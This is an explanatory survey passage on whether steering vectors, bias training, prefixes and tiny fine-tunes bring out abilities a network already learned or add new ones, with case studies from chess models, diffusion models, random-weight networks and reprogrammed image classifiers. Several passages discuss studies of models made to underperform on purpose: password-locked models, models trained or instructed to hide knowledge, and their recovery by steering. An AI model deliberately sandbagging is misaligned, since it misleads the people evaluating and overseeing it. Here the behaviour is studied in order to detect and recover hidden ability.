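Outsiders don't know exactly what Qwen or Gemma learned in pretraining, so any claim that an ability was already there is partly a guess. Researchers who train a small model themselves know every example it learned from and can save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. They can then compare what an intervention brings out with what the model had already learned. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did this with chess, and Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did it with pictures of coloured circles. In both experiments the interventions seem to elicit existing abilities, although neither experiment rules out that a different kind of edit could add new ones.

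### A language model that plays chess

Karvonen trained two models on 16 million games from Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Each game is a string of characters in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The larger model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying games from memory.

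Knowing the players' skill helps a model predict the next move, because beginners and experts play differently in the same position. Karvonen used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, to check whether the models estimate skill. On the larger model, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights.

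He then made a skill vector by the contrastive method. He averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, using turns 25 to 35, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. He added the vector to the bias terms of several layers (11 to 15 in the larger model), so it acted on every character. A vector built from the probe's weights worked slightly less well.

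The opponent was Stockfish 16, an open-source chess engine, at its weakest setting, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. Half of the experiments started from the normal opening position and half from a position after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of points won across 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and opening | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
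|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The vector adds only three to five points from the normal opening. Random openings lower the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%. The vector multiplies that lower score by 2.6, recovering about half of the loss.

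Karvonen's explanation is that people who open with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess, so a model that predicts their next move well should predict a bad one. His probe, trained on ordinary games, classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. It might misread strange games, but the vector's large effect also suggests that the model treats these games as low-skill. In a blog post about the work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, he writes that he can't tell whether the missing half is ability the model lacks in unfamiliar positions or ability that a better edit would bring out.

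### Does the steered model beat the players it learned from?

It almost certainly doesn't. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A score of 69.6% against a 1300-rated engine corresponds to a rating of about 1445, and 72.3% to about 1465. The players in the training games had an average rating of 1690. These ratings are not on quite the same scale, because the engine's comes from Stockfish's own tests and the players' come from Lichess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Lichess rating of about 1550 for Stockfish set one level above Karvonen's opponent. Even if Karvonen's opponent was that strong, the steered model would reach only about 1720, close to the average player in its training data and far below the 2050 that counted as strong for the probe.

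The small gain from the normal opening also fits this explanation. In an ordinary game, the model already imitates people who play better than it can, so steering it towards imitating stronger players helps little. After a random opening, it imitates people who play much worse than it can, and the vector largely stops this.

Even if the model had outplayed the people whose games it was trained on, that wouldn't have proved that the vector added anything, either. Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter chess models on Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500 without steering, simply by choosing moves at a very low temperature, which makes a model favour its likeliest choices. At temperature τ, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ).

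For example, suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% are split evenly among ten worse moves. A model that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At temperature τ = 0.5, the best move has weight 0.4² = 0.16 and the ten others together have 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, so the model plays the best move 82% of the time. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting a model that imitates the mixture exactly cannot beat the best of its experts. Their model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to less diverse data.

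*Transcendence* therefore describes a way for a model to outperform every one of its teachers by learning only from their games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) formalises three such ways.

Another chess paper, *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025), gives each player a style vector and gradually moves a weaker player's vector towards a stronger player's. Over 1,000 games at each step, the win rate against the stronger player rose roughly linearly until the two were about even. We would expect parity once the vectors are the same, so the experiment shows that skill varies smoothly between two players but doesn't test whether changing the vector can produce better play than the stronger player's.

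### How often the edits failed

The model needs some record of where the pieces are, and Karvonen tested whether he could edit it. He found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations, and checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, 41% were legal. With it, 92.0% were legal for the larger model and 90.4% for the smaller one. Choosing the best edit strength separately for each move cut illegal moves to about 2%, which suggests that most of them came from the edit rather than from an inaccurate internal record of the board.

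The edits also had side effects. Deleting one pawn made the model's record of the others less clear. When the skill vector was too strong, the model wrote illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used only strengths at which more than 98% of moves were legal.

The best probe identified 99.6% of squares correctly, but the internal board may still be inexact. A board has 64 squares, so if errors were independent, the probe would get the whole board right only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of the time. A reader raised this issue about Karvonen's earlier results in a comment titled *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*.

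Karvonen also reports results for the best settings he found, which somewhat overstates the vector's effect. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which steers another chess network, guards against this by choosing the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles and scoring it on the other half, over 200 random splits. The gain from random openings is too large for selection to explain, but the 2.7-point gain from the normal opening could shrink under the same test.

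### A chess model with a skill setting

Karvonen couldn't say how well his model was able to play from random openings. Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts human moves, takes the player's rating as an input, so researchers can check whether it is able to find a move that it misses at a low rating. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. The weights are the same at every rating, so the model has the ability to find these moves.

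Jiao and colleagues then left the rating low and tried two ways to elicit the good moves. First, they steered the model with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Venhoff and colleagues used to sort sentences. They amplified the features that matched a chess concept in the position, such as a threat to a particular piece. Second, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into moves, on the correct answers. The table shows how often the model found the best move.

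| Rating given to Maia-2 | Untouched | Random features | Steering | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

With the untouched model's 89.4% in the top band as the target, steering in the lowest band recovers 28.3 of the 75.0 points in the gap, or 38%, and the new output layer recovers 91%. As with the password-locked models, steering failed to elicit most of an ability the model demonstrably had, even though Jiao and colleagues used labels to pick the features and tuned the steering strength for each concept and rating.

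The output layer's success is harder to interpret, because it trained on the answers. Jiao and colleagues argue that a linear layer can only reweight what the activations already contain, but this is a version of the frozen-weights argument and has the same flaw. They trained one layer for each of 71 concepts, and in all but the lowest band these layers did worse than the untouched model on concepts other than their own. They read this as specialisation, but a layer that had learned a narrow rule such as "move the threatened piece" would behave the same way. Another experiment is more convincing. Layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still scored 80.0% in the lowest band, so the low-rating activations must contain the relevant information in much the same form.

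Probing results are consistent with this. Jiao and colleagues tested 172 chess concepts and could read them from the activations with about 96% accuracy at every rating, with a typical variation of 0.57 points. However, *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced the model, reported that the model's recognition of several concepts varied with the rating and dropped after the layers that take the rating into account. The results may differ because the two studies read the activations at different points and tested different concepts.

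The rating setting also affects how the model computes a move, not just which move it picks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined forks, in which one piece attacks two others, using only positions where the model plays the fork at every rating. At each of 18 steps up in rating, the layers responsible for the move were deeper in the network. Low and high settings can therefore reach the same move by somewhat different computations, and a single skill vector may not capture the difference.

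Researchers also know that a model trained to withhold an ability has that ability. When Hofstätter and colleagues tested such models on writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the most resistant ones.

### Small blue circles

The chess experiments show what a finished model can do under different conditions, whereas Park and colleagues followed models through training to find out when an ability appears and whether an intervention can bring it out earlier.

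The researchers trained diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, to draw circles in images 32 pixels wide. A short list of numbers told the model each circle's colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to draw a small blue circle, which required combining a familiar colour and a familiar size in a way the model had never seen.

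Park and colleagues tracked progress in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each property. If colour runs from red (0) to blue (1) and size from large (0) to small (1), a small blue circle is at (1, 1). At each checkpoint they prompted the model for small blue circles, used a classifier to judge the colour and size of the images, and plotted the average as a point.

The points trace a path, and its shape depends on what they call the concept signal, which is how much the image changes when one property changes:

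σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

G is the process that turns the properties z into an image. A vivid red and a vivid blue give colour a stronger signal than two similar purples, and models learn the property with the stronger signal faster. When colour is much stronger, a model asked for a small blue circle draws large blue ones early in training, because they are the nearest thing it has seen. Its learning path heads for (1, 0) and then turns sharply towards (1, 1). Park and colleagues suspected that the model learns to combine colour and size at this turn, before its ordinary output shows it.

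To test this, they took checkpoints from before and after the turn and asked for small blue circles in three ways:

- With the ordinary description.
- With an edit to the model's internal encoding h of the description, h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large, which strengthens the "blue" part and weakens the "large" part. They tried four values each of α and β.
- With an exaggerated description, for example a blue of (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue.

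The internal edit and the exaggerated description both began to work at about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. The ordinary description took about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. So for roughly 2,000 steps, the models could draw small blue circles but didn't when asked normally.

Before the turn, neither method worked. The same edit failed at one checkpoint and worked at a slightly later one, so the difference must come from what the model learned in between. If the edit had produced small blue circles before the turn, that would have meant either that the edit was supplying the missing ability or that the model had the ability earlier than the path suggests. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its description more closely, also helped only after the turn.

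The result covers only edits of this kind, though. The directions for "blue" and "large" came from the model's own encoder, and Park and colleagues chose only their strengths. An edit trained on pictures of small blue circles, which they didn't try, might have worked before the turn, much as an edit trained on random tokens made LLaMA output them.

The exaggerated description, which is still a prompt, worked as early as the internal edit did. By the prompt test, this is good evidence of elicitation, but it also means that steering gave no special access to the hidden ability here.

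Park and colleagues think after the turn, training mostly teaches the model to connect descriptions to an ability it has already acquired. They tested this by putting the part of the finished model that encodes descriptions into earlier checkpoints. In some runs this produced small blue circles at about the time the other methods began to work, but in others it didn't, so the explanation is at best partly right.

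The gap was more striking with celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. A model trained on men with hats, men without hats and women without hats never learned to respond to a request for a woman with a hat, even after 2 million steps. Editing the internal encoding produced such images from about 500,000 steps onwards. An evaluator using ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. When smiling women were the unseen combination, the path turned as before, but the model hadn't fully learned to generate them by the end of training.

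Park and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of two or three independent properties are simpler than real concepts, which may be hierarchical or relational. They hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly and consistently, which goes well beyond this evidence.

### Other training histories

Later work supports parts of this account. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reproduces and explains the curved paths in a simplified mathematical model. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar delay in small transformers on eight tasks. At checkpoints where a model couldn't yet produce the correct answer, a probe could already read it from the activations. But the paper warns that a probe does some learning of its own, so its success doesn't show that the model could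 have used the information. Park and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because the model itself drew the circles.

There is less support for the claim that abilities appear consistently across training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with many saved checkpoints, and compared ten models of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. The same ability appeared at different points in training, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. The study counted an ability as present only when the model's top prediction was correct, which is closer to Park and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts, where the runs also differed. These results therefore don't show that the hidden ability arrives at random,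 but they do show that one training run is a poor guide to when, or whether, an ability will appear in another.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the closest equivalent in a full-sized language model. It applied reinforcement learning to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using synthetic grade-school arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 0.5. After 3,896 billion tokens, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.

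The same method added almost nothing to the early checkpoint and a lot to the later one, so most of the later model's gain must depend on its extra pretraining. That favours elicitation, although the later checkpoint may also have gained more because it already solved a few problems, which gave the rewards something to reinforce. The small gain from random rewards suggests that the correctness signal mattered too. This experiment used reinforcement learning, but researchers could run the same comparison with a trained steering vector. If the vector raised scores at the early checkpoint, where reinforcement learning didn't, it would be hard to argue that it had only elicited existing ability.

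## Networks with frozen random weights and trained biases

An untrained network with random weights should have no existing ability to elicit. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs when only its biases are trained. This is the strongest theoretical argument against treating frozen weights as evidence that an ability was already present. It applies only partly to steering vectors, which have far fewer adjustable values than a full set of biases.

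### Choosing a function with biases

A network with three hidden units is enough to show the idea. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, let x lie between −1 and 1, and take

f(x) = relu(x + b₁) + relu(−x + b₂) + relu(2x + b₃)

The weights are fixed at 1, −1 and 2. A bias of −M switches a unit off if M is large enough to keep the unit's input from rising above zero. Here M = 2 is enough.

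| Biases (b₁, b₂, b₃) | f(x) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −2) | the absolute value of x |
| (0, −2, −2) | relu(x) |
| (1, −2, −2) | x + 1 |
| (1, 1, −2) | 2 for every x |

The biases select the function, and nothing about the weights favours one row over another.

However, with these three units, no choice of biases can make f peak in the middle, as 1 − |x| does, because each ReLU is convex and the network adds them with positive signs. A wide random network doesn't have this limit because some of its units have negative output weights.

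Williams and colleagues' theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer whose weights are all drawn uniformly from −R to R and then frozen. For any continuous target function, error tolerance and small probability of failure, there is a width at which, with at most that probability of failure, some choice of biases brings the network within the tolerance for every input in the set. The activation function must be continuous and exactly zero below some threshold, and it must allow universal approximation even when every parameter is smaller in magnitude than some bound below R. Relu meets these conditions. The smooth activation functions common in language models approach zero without reaching it, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

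The proof starts from the classical result that some ordinary trained network approximates the target. If the random network has enough units, a few of them will by chance have nearly the same weights as the units of that trained network. The biases switch off the rest.

The proof can require an absurdly large number of hidden units. A weight drawn uniformly from −R to R lands within 0.01R of a given value 1% of the time. A unit with one input and one output has two weights, so about one unit in 10,000 matches on both. A unit that reads a 784-pixel image and feeds ten outputs has 794 weights, and the chance of a match is 1 in 10¹⁵⁸⁸. Williams and colleagues say that their proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude, and they present it only as a proof of existence. The width also depends on the target function, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network of a given size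 can compute every function.

### One set of weights, seven tasks

The experiments needed far fewer units. Williams and colleagues drew one set of random weights for a network with 32,000 hidden units and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. Each task had ten classes of small greyscale images, such as handwritten digits, Japanese characters or clothing. For comparison, they trained all of the roughly 25 million parameters of a network with the same architecture. Training only the biases did about as well on most tasks and was significantly worse only on the Japanese characters.

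The weights were chosen without using any images, so everything the network learned about digits or clothing must be in the biases. One could reply that the random weights supplied a large stock of features and the biases only selected among them. Another experiment partly supports this. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 hidden units, training a mask that could only switch units on or off reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for training biases, so selection alone can provide most of the accuracy. But the mask kept about 4,500 units, and finding a good subset among the more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ subsets of that size required a training set.

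In recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, training only the biases failed to reproduce an oscillating signal when the random weights were too small, whereas training all the weights worked at every scale. On a simulated reaching task, bias training needed about ten times as many passes through the data as full training.

### Random transformers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tried a similar experiment on transformers. They froze the randomly initialised middle layers and trained only the two ends: the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a vector, and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. The models had two layers and learned four tasks:

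- adding two numbers modulo 199, tested on pairs held out of training
- finding an earlier marker in a sequence and giving the value paired with it
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- judging whether a string of up to 60 brackets balances

The table shows median test accuracy over ten random starts, where width is the length of the residual stream vector.

| Task | Random middle, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random middle, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
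|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding a marker | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Balancing brackets | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

The random layers were sufficient for every task when the model was wide enough, so width matters here as it does in the theorem. Training only the unembedding was not enough for any task, and a model trained this way scored 0.4% on unseen sums modulo 199.

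Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training and need only a suitable encoding of the input. They find that the trained embeddings confine the activations to a few directions, in which the frozen layers happen to carry out the right calculation. The transformer architecture also contributes, since a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, reached only 53% accuracy on ten-digit addition. But it is strange to call these abilities "present" when nobody could have detected them in the random layers without first training the embeddings on the task.

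The random layers did much worse at tasks that need a lot of stored information. When the models had to memorise random number pairs, the fully trained model stored 2.9 bits per trained parameter. The random one stored 0.4, roughly the same as the ReFT edit stored for random tokens. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 14 and 4 equally likely tokens, respectively. Full training reached a loss of 2.64 with 0.7 million parameters. The random model's sentences were mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense, and adding more random layers didn't help.

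Training in this experiment is more flexible than steering because trained embeddings supply a different vector for each token, while a steering vector is the same for all tokens. Embeddings are also weights, so only the middle of the network stayed frozen.

### Reprogrammed image classifiers

Researchers repurposed frozen networks by changing their inputs before anyone steered language models. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) used six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers put a small image from a new task in the centre of a larger picture and used gradient descent to train the pixels of the frame around it, which was the same for every image. They then assigned the first ten ImageNet categories to the new answers. In a task that involved counting squares, for example, "white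 shark" meant three squares.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that a fixed frame is equivalent to a bias in the first layer. With such frames, the networks counted squares with 98% to nearly 100% accuracy and recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 98%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, they reached 59% to 69%. Scrambling the pixels of the digits made little difference, so the results didn't depend on digits resembling photographs.

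The frame can change how the network processes the image only if the network is nonlinear, as in the three-unit example. In a linear model, the frame just adds a constant to the output.

When they repeated the digit experiment on networks with random weights, five of the six did far worse. They concluded that the original training matters, but suggested that poorly scaled random weights might explain the drop. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) tested that explanation. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić ran 50 images of random noise through each network to set the averages, then froze everything. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits for the architectures used in both studies.

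| Network | Trained on photographs | Random weights, Elsayed and colleagues | Random weights, Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 72.0 |

Most of the difference between trained and random networks has gone, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Englert and Lazić also blended the digit into the trained picture instead of framing it, and these scores are for one of many blending ratios they tried.

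In 2018, the method worked on trained networks and mostly failed on random ones, but much of that failure came from the set-up. The failure was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the method drew on what the trained networks had learned. In the weaker-model test, failure is good evidence of elicitation only if someone has tried hard to make the method work on the weaker model. The random networks still trail the trained ones by 6 to 23 points, and neither study reports results for random networks on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

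### From biases to steering vectors

A steering vector also shifts biases, but it can't shift each one separately. If an MLP multiplies the activation h by a matrix W and adds biases b, then

W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)

so the biases shift by Wv. (This ignores the rescaling that usually comes before an MLP.) GPT-2-XL has 1,600 entries in its residual stream and 6,400 hidden units in each MLP. Choosing the shift for 1,600 of those units determines it for the other 4,800. One vector for each of the model's 48 layers comes to 76,800 numbers, against 307,200 hidden units.

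Steering the three-unit network means replacing x with x + v, which changes its three biases by v, −v and 2v. If the biases all start at zero, f(x) is 3x for positive x and −x for negative x, and steering only shifts this graph left or right. No value of v produces |x| or relu(x), although setting the three biases independently can produce both. Similarly, when a vector is added at one layer of a large model, the later layers compute the same function as before on a shifted input.

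Englert and Lazić identify a case where this restriction disappears. They prove that adding a constant to the input can reprogram a two-layer random network to perform certain simple classification tasks almost perfectly, if the hidden layer is no wider than the input. In that case W can effectively be inverted, so the constant can set every bias independently. The MLPs in transformers are usually wider than the residual stream, so the construction doesn't apply to them.

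They also prove that training can make reprogramming harder. If the same kind of network trains long enough on neatly separable data, there are tasks on which no added constant does better than guessing. The setting is narrow, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that more training always leaves more to elicit.

For language models, the available evidence favours trained networks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained a prefix, a set of vectors that the model processes as if they came before the text. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, this barely beat always guessing the most common label, while on the pretrained GPT-2 it did as well as the alternatives or better. The comparison did not include anything like the later repair of the image networks, so it is suggestive at most.

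### Attention patterns that a prefix can't change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that trained prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, because a prefix can't change the relative attention the model pays to the tokens of the actual text.

The reason is in the formula for attention with a prefix, which *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) writes out. A token's attention weight is its similarity to the current token's query, divided by the total over all the tokens. Suppose two tokens have similarities of 7 and 3, so their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A prefix with a similarity of 10 raises the total to 20, and the weights become 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5. The head now gives half its attention to the prefix, but it still favours the first token over the second by 7 to 3. If a task needs it to favour the second, no prefix at that layer will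 help. Petrov and colleagues conclude that such methods can't learn tasks that require new attention patterns.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its pretraining data, and a prompt as evidence about which task is the current one. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can't raise a probability of zero, so a prompt can't select a task that has zero probability under the predictor. They argue that only tuning the weights overcomes limits of this kind.

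These limits aren't absolute, because the formula describes only one layer. A prefix changes what later layers receive, which can change their attention. In a later paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), Petrov and colleagues make the claim in the title. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a prompt can make even a fully random transformer of a particular class reproduce a standard statistical estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on those most similar to the input. The examples must come from the prompt, since random weights contain none.

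A steering vector can redirect attention in a way that a prefix can't, because it shifts both the query q of the current token and the key k of each earlier token. The score q·k becomes (q + a)·(k + c), where a and c come from the vector. The extra term a·k can differ from one earlier token to the next. If it adds 2 to the second token's score, it multiplies that token's similarity by about 7.4, and the balance between the first and second tokens changes from 7:3 to about 7:22.

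Adding a constant vector doesn't change the term q·k, which the head uses to match the content of one token with that of another. If a frozen head doesn't match a marker with its earlier copy, a constant vector at that layer won't make it do so. Steering can make heads prefer certain tokens, but a new matching rule has to come from what later layers do with the shifted activations.

### Activations that prompts can't reach

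A related claim has spread through the steering literature. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) mentions in its related work that steering moves the residual stream to points that almost surely no prompt produces. If so, steering seems to do more than bring out what a clever prompt could have found.

The original argument is in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). Prompts up to a given maximum length can produce only finitely many activations. These take up no volume in the continuous space of possible activations, and a steered activation would have to match one exactly. Mishra and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for both random and ordinary contrastive steering vectors. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

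The theorem is sound but implies less than it seems to, because it concerns exact equality. Adding a vector a billionth as long as a normal steering vector would also move the activations to a point that no prompt reaches, yet the model's output would almost certainly stay the same. The theorem therefore applies to trivial edits as well as powerful ones. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close a prompt can get to the steered activations, and they note that the theorem doesn't cover quantised models, which round their numbers. They also write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, which overstates the result, since different activations can produce the same words.

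Their experiments used three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The nearest match to a steered activation was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. They then put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model often behaved as if steered, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples.

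A prompt and a vector can lead to similar behaviour through different internal states, so the prompt test should compare scores. A mismatch in activations doesn't mean the prompt failed to reproduce the gain.

Prompts are easy to express as edits to activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) writes the effect of a prompt as a change to the activations of each later token. A single fixed vector usually can't reproduce this change, because it varies from token to token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition for a method that steers through a prefix, and the required vector depends on the current activation.

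Tan and colleagues' results are good evidence that an unusual internal state needn't involve a new ability. They made each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, hide its knowledge in two ways, by instructing it to underperform and by training it with a password lock. They then used 40 labelled questions to calculate a direction at one layer, and edited the activations along it. Average accuracy on easy science questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for LoRA and 92% for the unlocked models. The direction was nearly perpendicular to the one separating the models' honest and underperforming states (the median absolute cosine similarity was 0.05). The edit therefore used an unfamiliar internal state to restore an ability that Tan and colleagues knew the models had. This result also qualifies the earlier finding that steering is ineffective on password-locked models.

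### What "already in the network" can mean

In the loosest sense, a network already has an ability if some allowed edit makes it show that ability. By that definition, a wide random network already contains a digit classifier, a bracket checker and any other continuous function that an allowed edit can make it approximate. The definition isn't wrong, but it counts abilities as already present even in networks that have never learned anything, so we can't use it to determine what pretraining contributed.

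A comparative definition is more useful. An ability is in the trained weights to the extent that an edit has to add less to them than to random weights to produce it. By this definition, training on photographs contributed fairly little to the reprogrammed digit classifiers, since random networks came within several points of most of them. Training contributed a great deal in the children's stories experiment, where random layers needed about 14 times as many trained parameters to reach the same loss.

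The mathematics results would probably resemble the story results even more closely. A randomly initialised Qwen2.5-1.5B with one steering vector per layer would almost certainly score close to zero on grade-school problems, because it couldn't write English and training by reward would have no correct answers to reinforce. The 43,000 numbers in the vectors can't plausibly replace what pretraining stores in 1.5 billion weights.

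If an edit works better on a pretrained model than on a random network, pretraining supplied something the edit needed. But a model that had learned everything except one crucial step would also pass this test. An earlier checkpoint, or a sibling model that never saw the relevant data, is a stricter comparison. Even then, we need to measure how many bits of information the edit itself supplied.

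## Counting the parameters and bits a gain needs

Comparing a trained model with a random network or an earlier checkpoint shows whether an edit depends on pretraining, but not how much the edit itself contributes. To try to measure that contribution, some researchers train as few parameters as possible and see how much of the gain remains. Others estimate, in bits, how much a model learns from its training examples that also helps on new ones. Nearly all of these researchers train weights, so applying their results to steering vectors takes some care.

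### How few parameters are enough

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve fits the results across task formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

As a hypothetical example, if such a curve is plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters and reaches 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000, but reaches 99% only at about 130,000. The last few percent of a gain can therefore take far more parameters than the first half.

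Because the parameters were chosen at random, the choice carries no information about the task. If researchers had searched for the best 100 parameters out of 8 billion, the choice could have carried about 2,800 bits, more than the 1,600 bits that 100 numbers hold at 16 bits each.

A later method needs even fewer parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, start from the problem that LoRA can't be made very small. Even at rank 1, it trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

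W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions along which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share, so the update can only recombine W's strongest directions.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. The last column is calculated from their scores.

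| Trained parameters | Average score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 91% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 characters of text. That is too little to store much mathematics, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning mostly elicited an ability the model already had.

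The percentages are less exact than they look, because the untrained and fully tuned scores come from another team's runs and one of the six benchmarks has only 30 problems. The headline result on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) is less reliable still. Morris and colleagues write that 13 parameters raised the model from 76% to 91%, but their table lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, so they may have quoted the wrong baseline. From 88.2%, the gain would be about 3 points rather than 15.

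The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K and 120 reached 84%, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Training on solutions worked best with at least a million parameters. They suggest that a worked solution makes the model learn every word, including words that don't affect whether the answer is right, while a reward only marks the answer as right or wrong. So needing a million parameters doesn't show that training taught the model a new ability, since some of those parameters may be storing the wording.

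*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a LoRA trained on 100 problems matched the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the LoRA learned to copy the trained model's probabilities for every next token, which carry far more information than 100 answers. It also changed 0.27% to 0.49% of the parameters, which is at least about 19 million in a 7-billion-parameter model.

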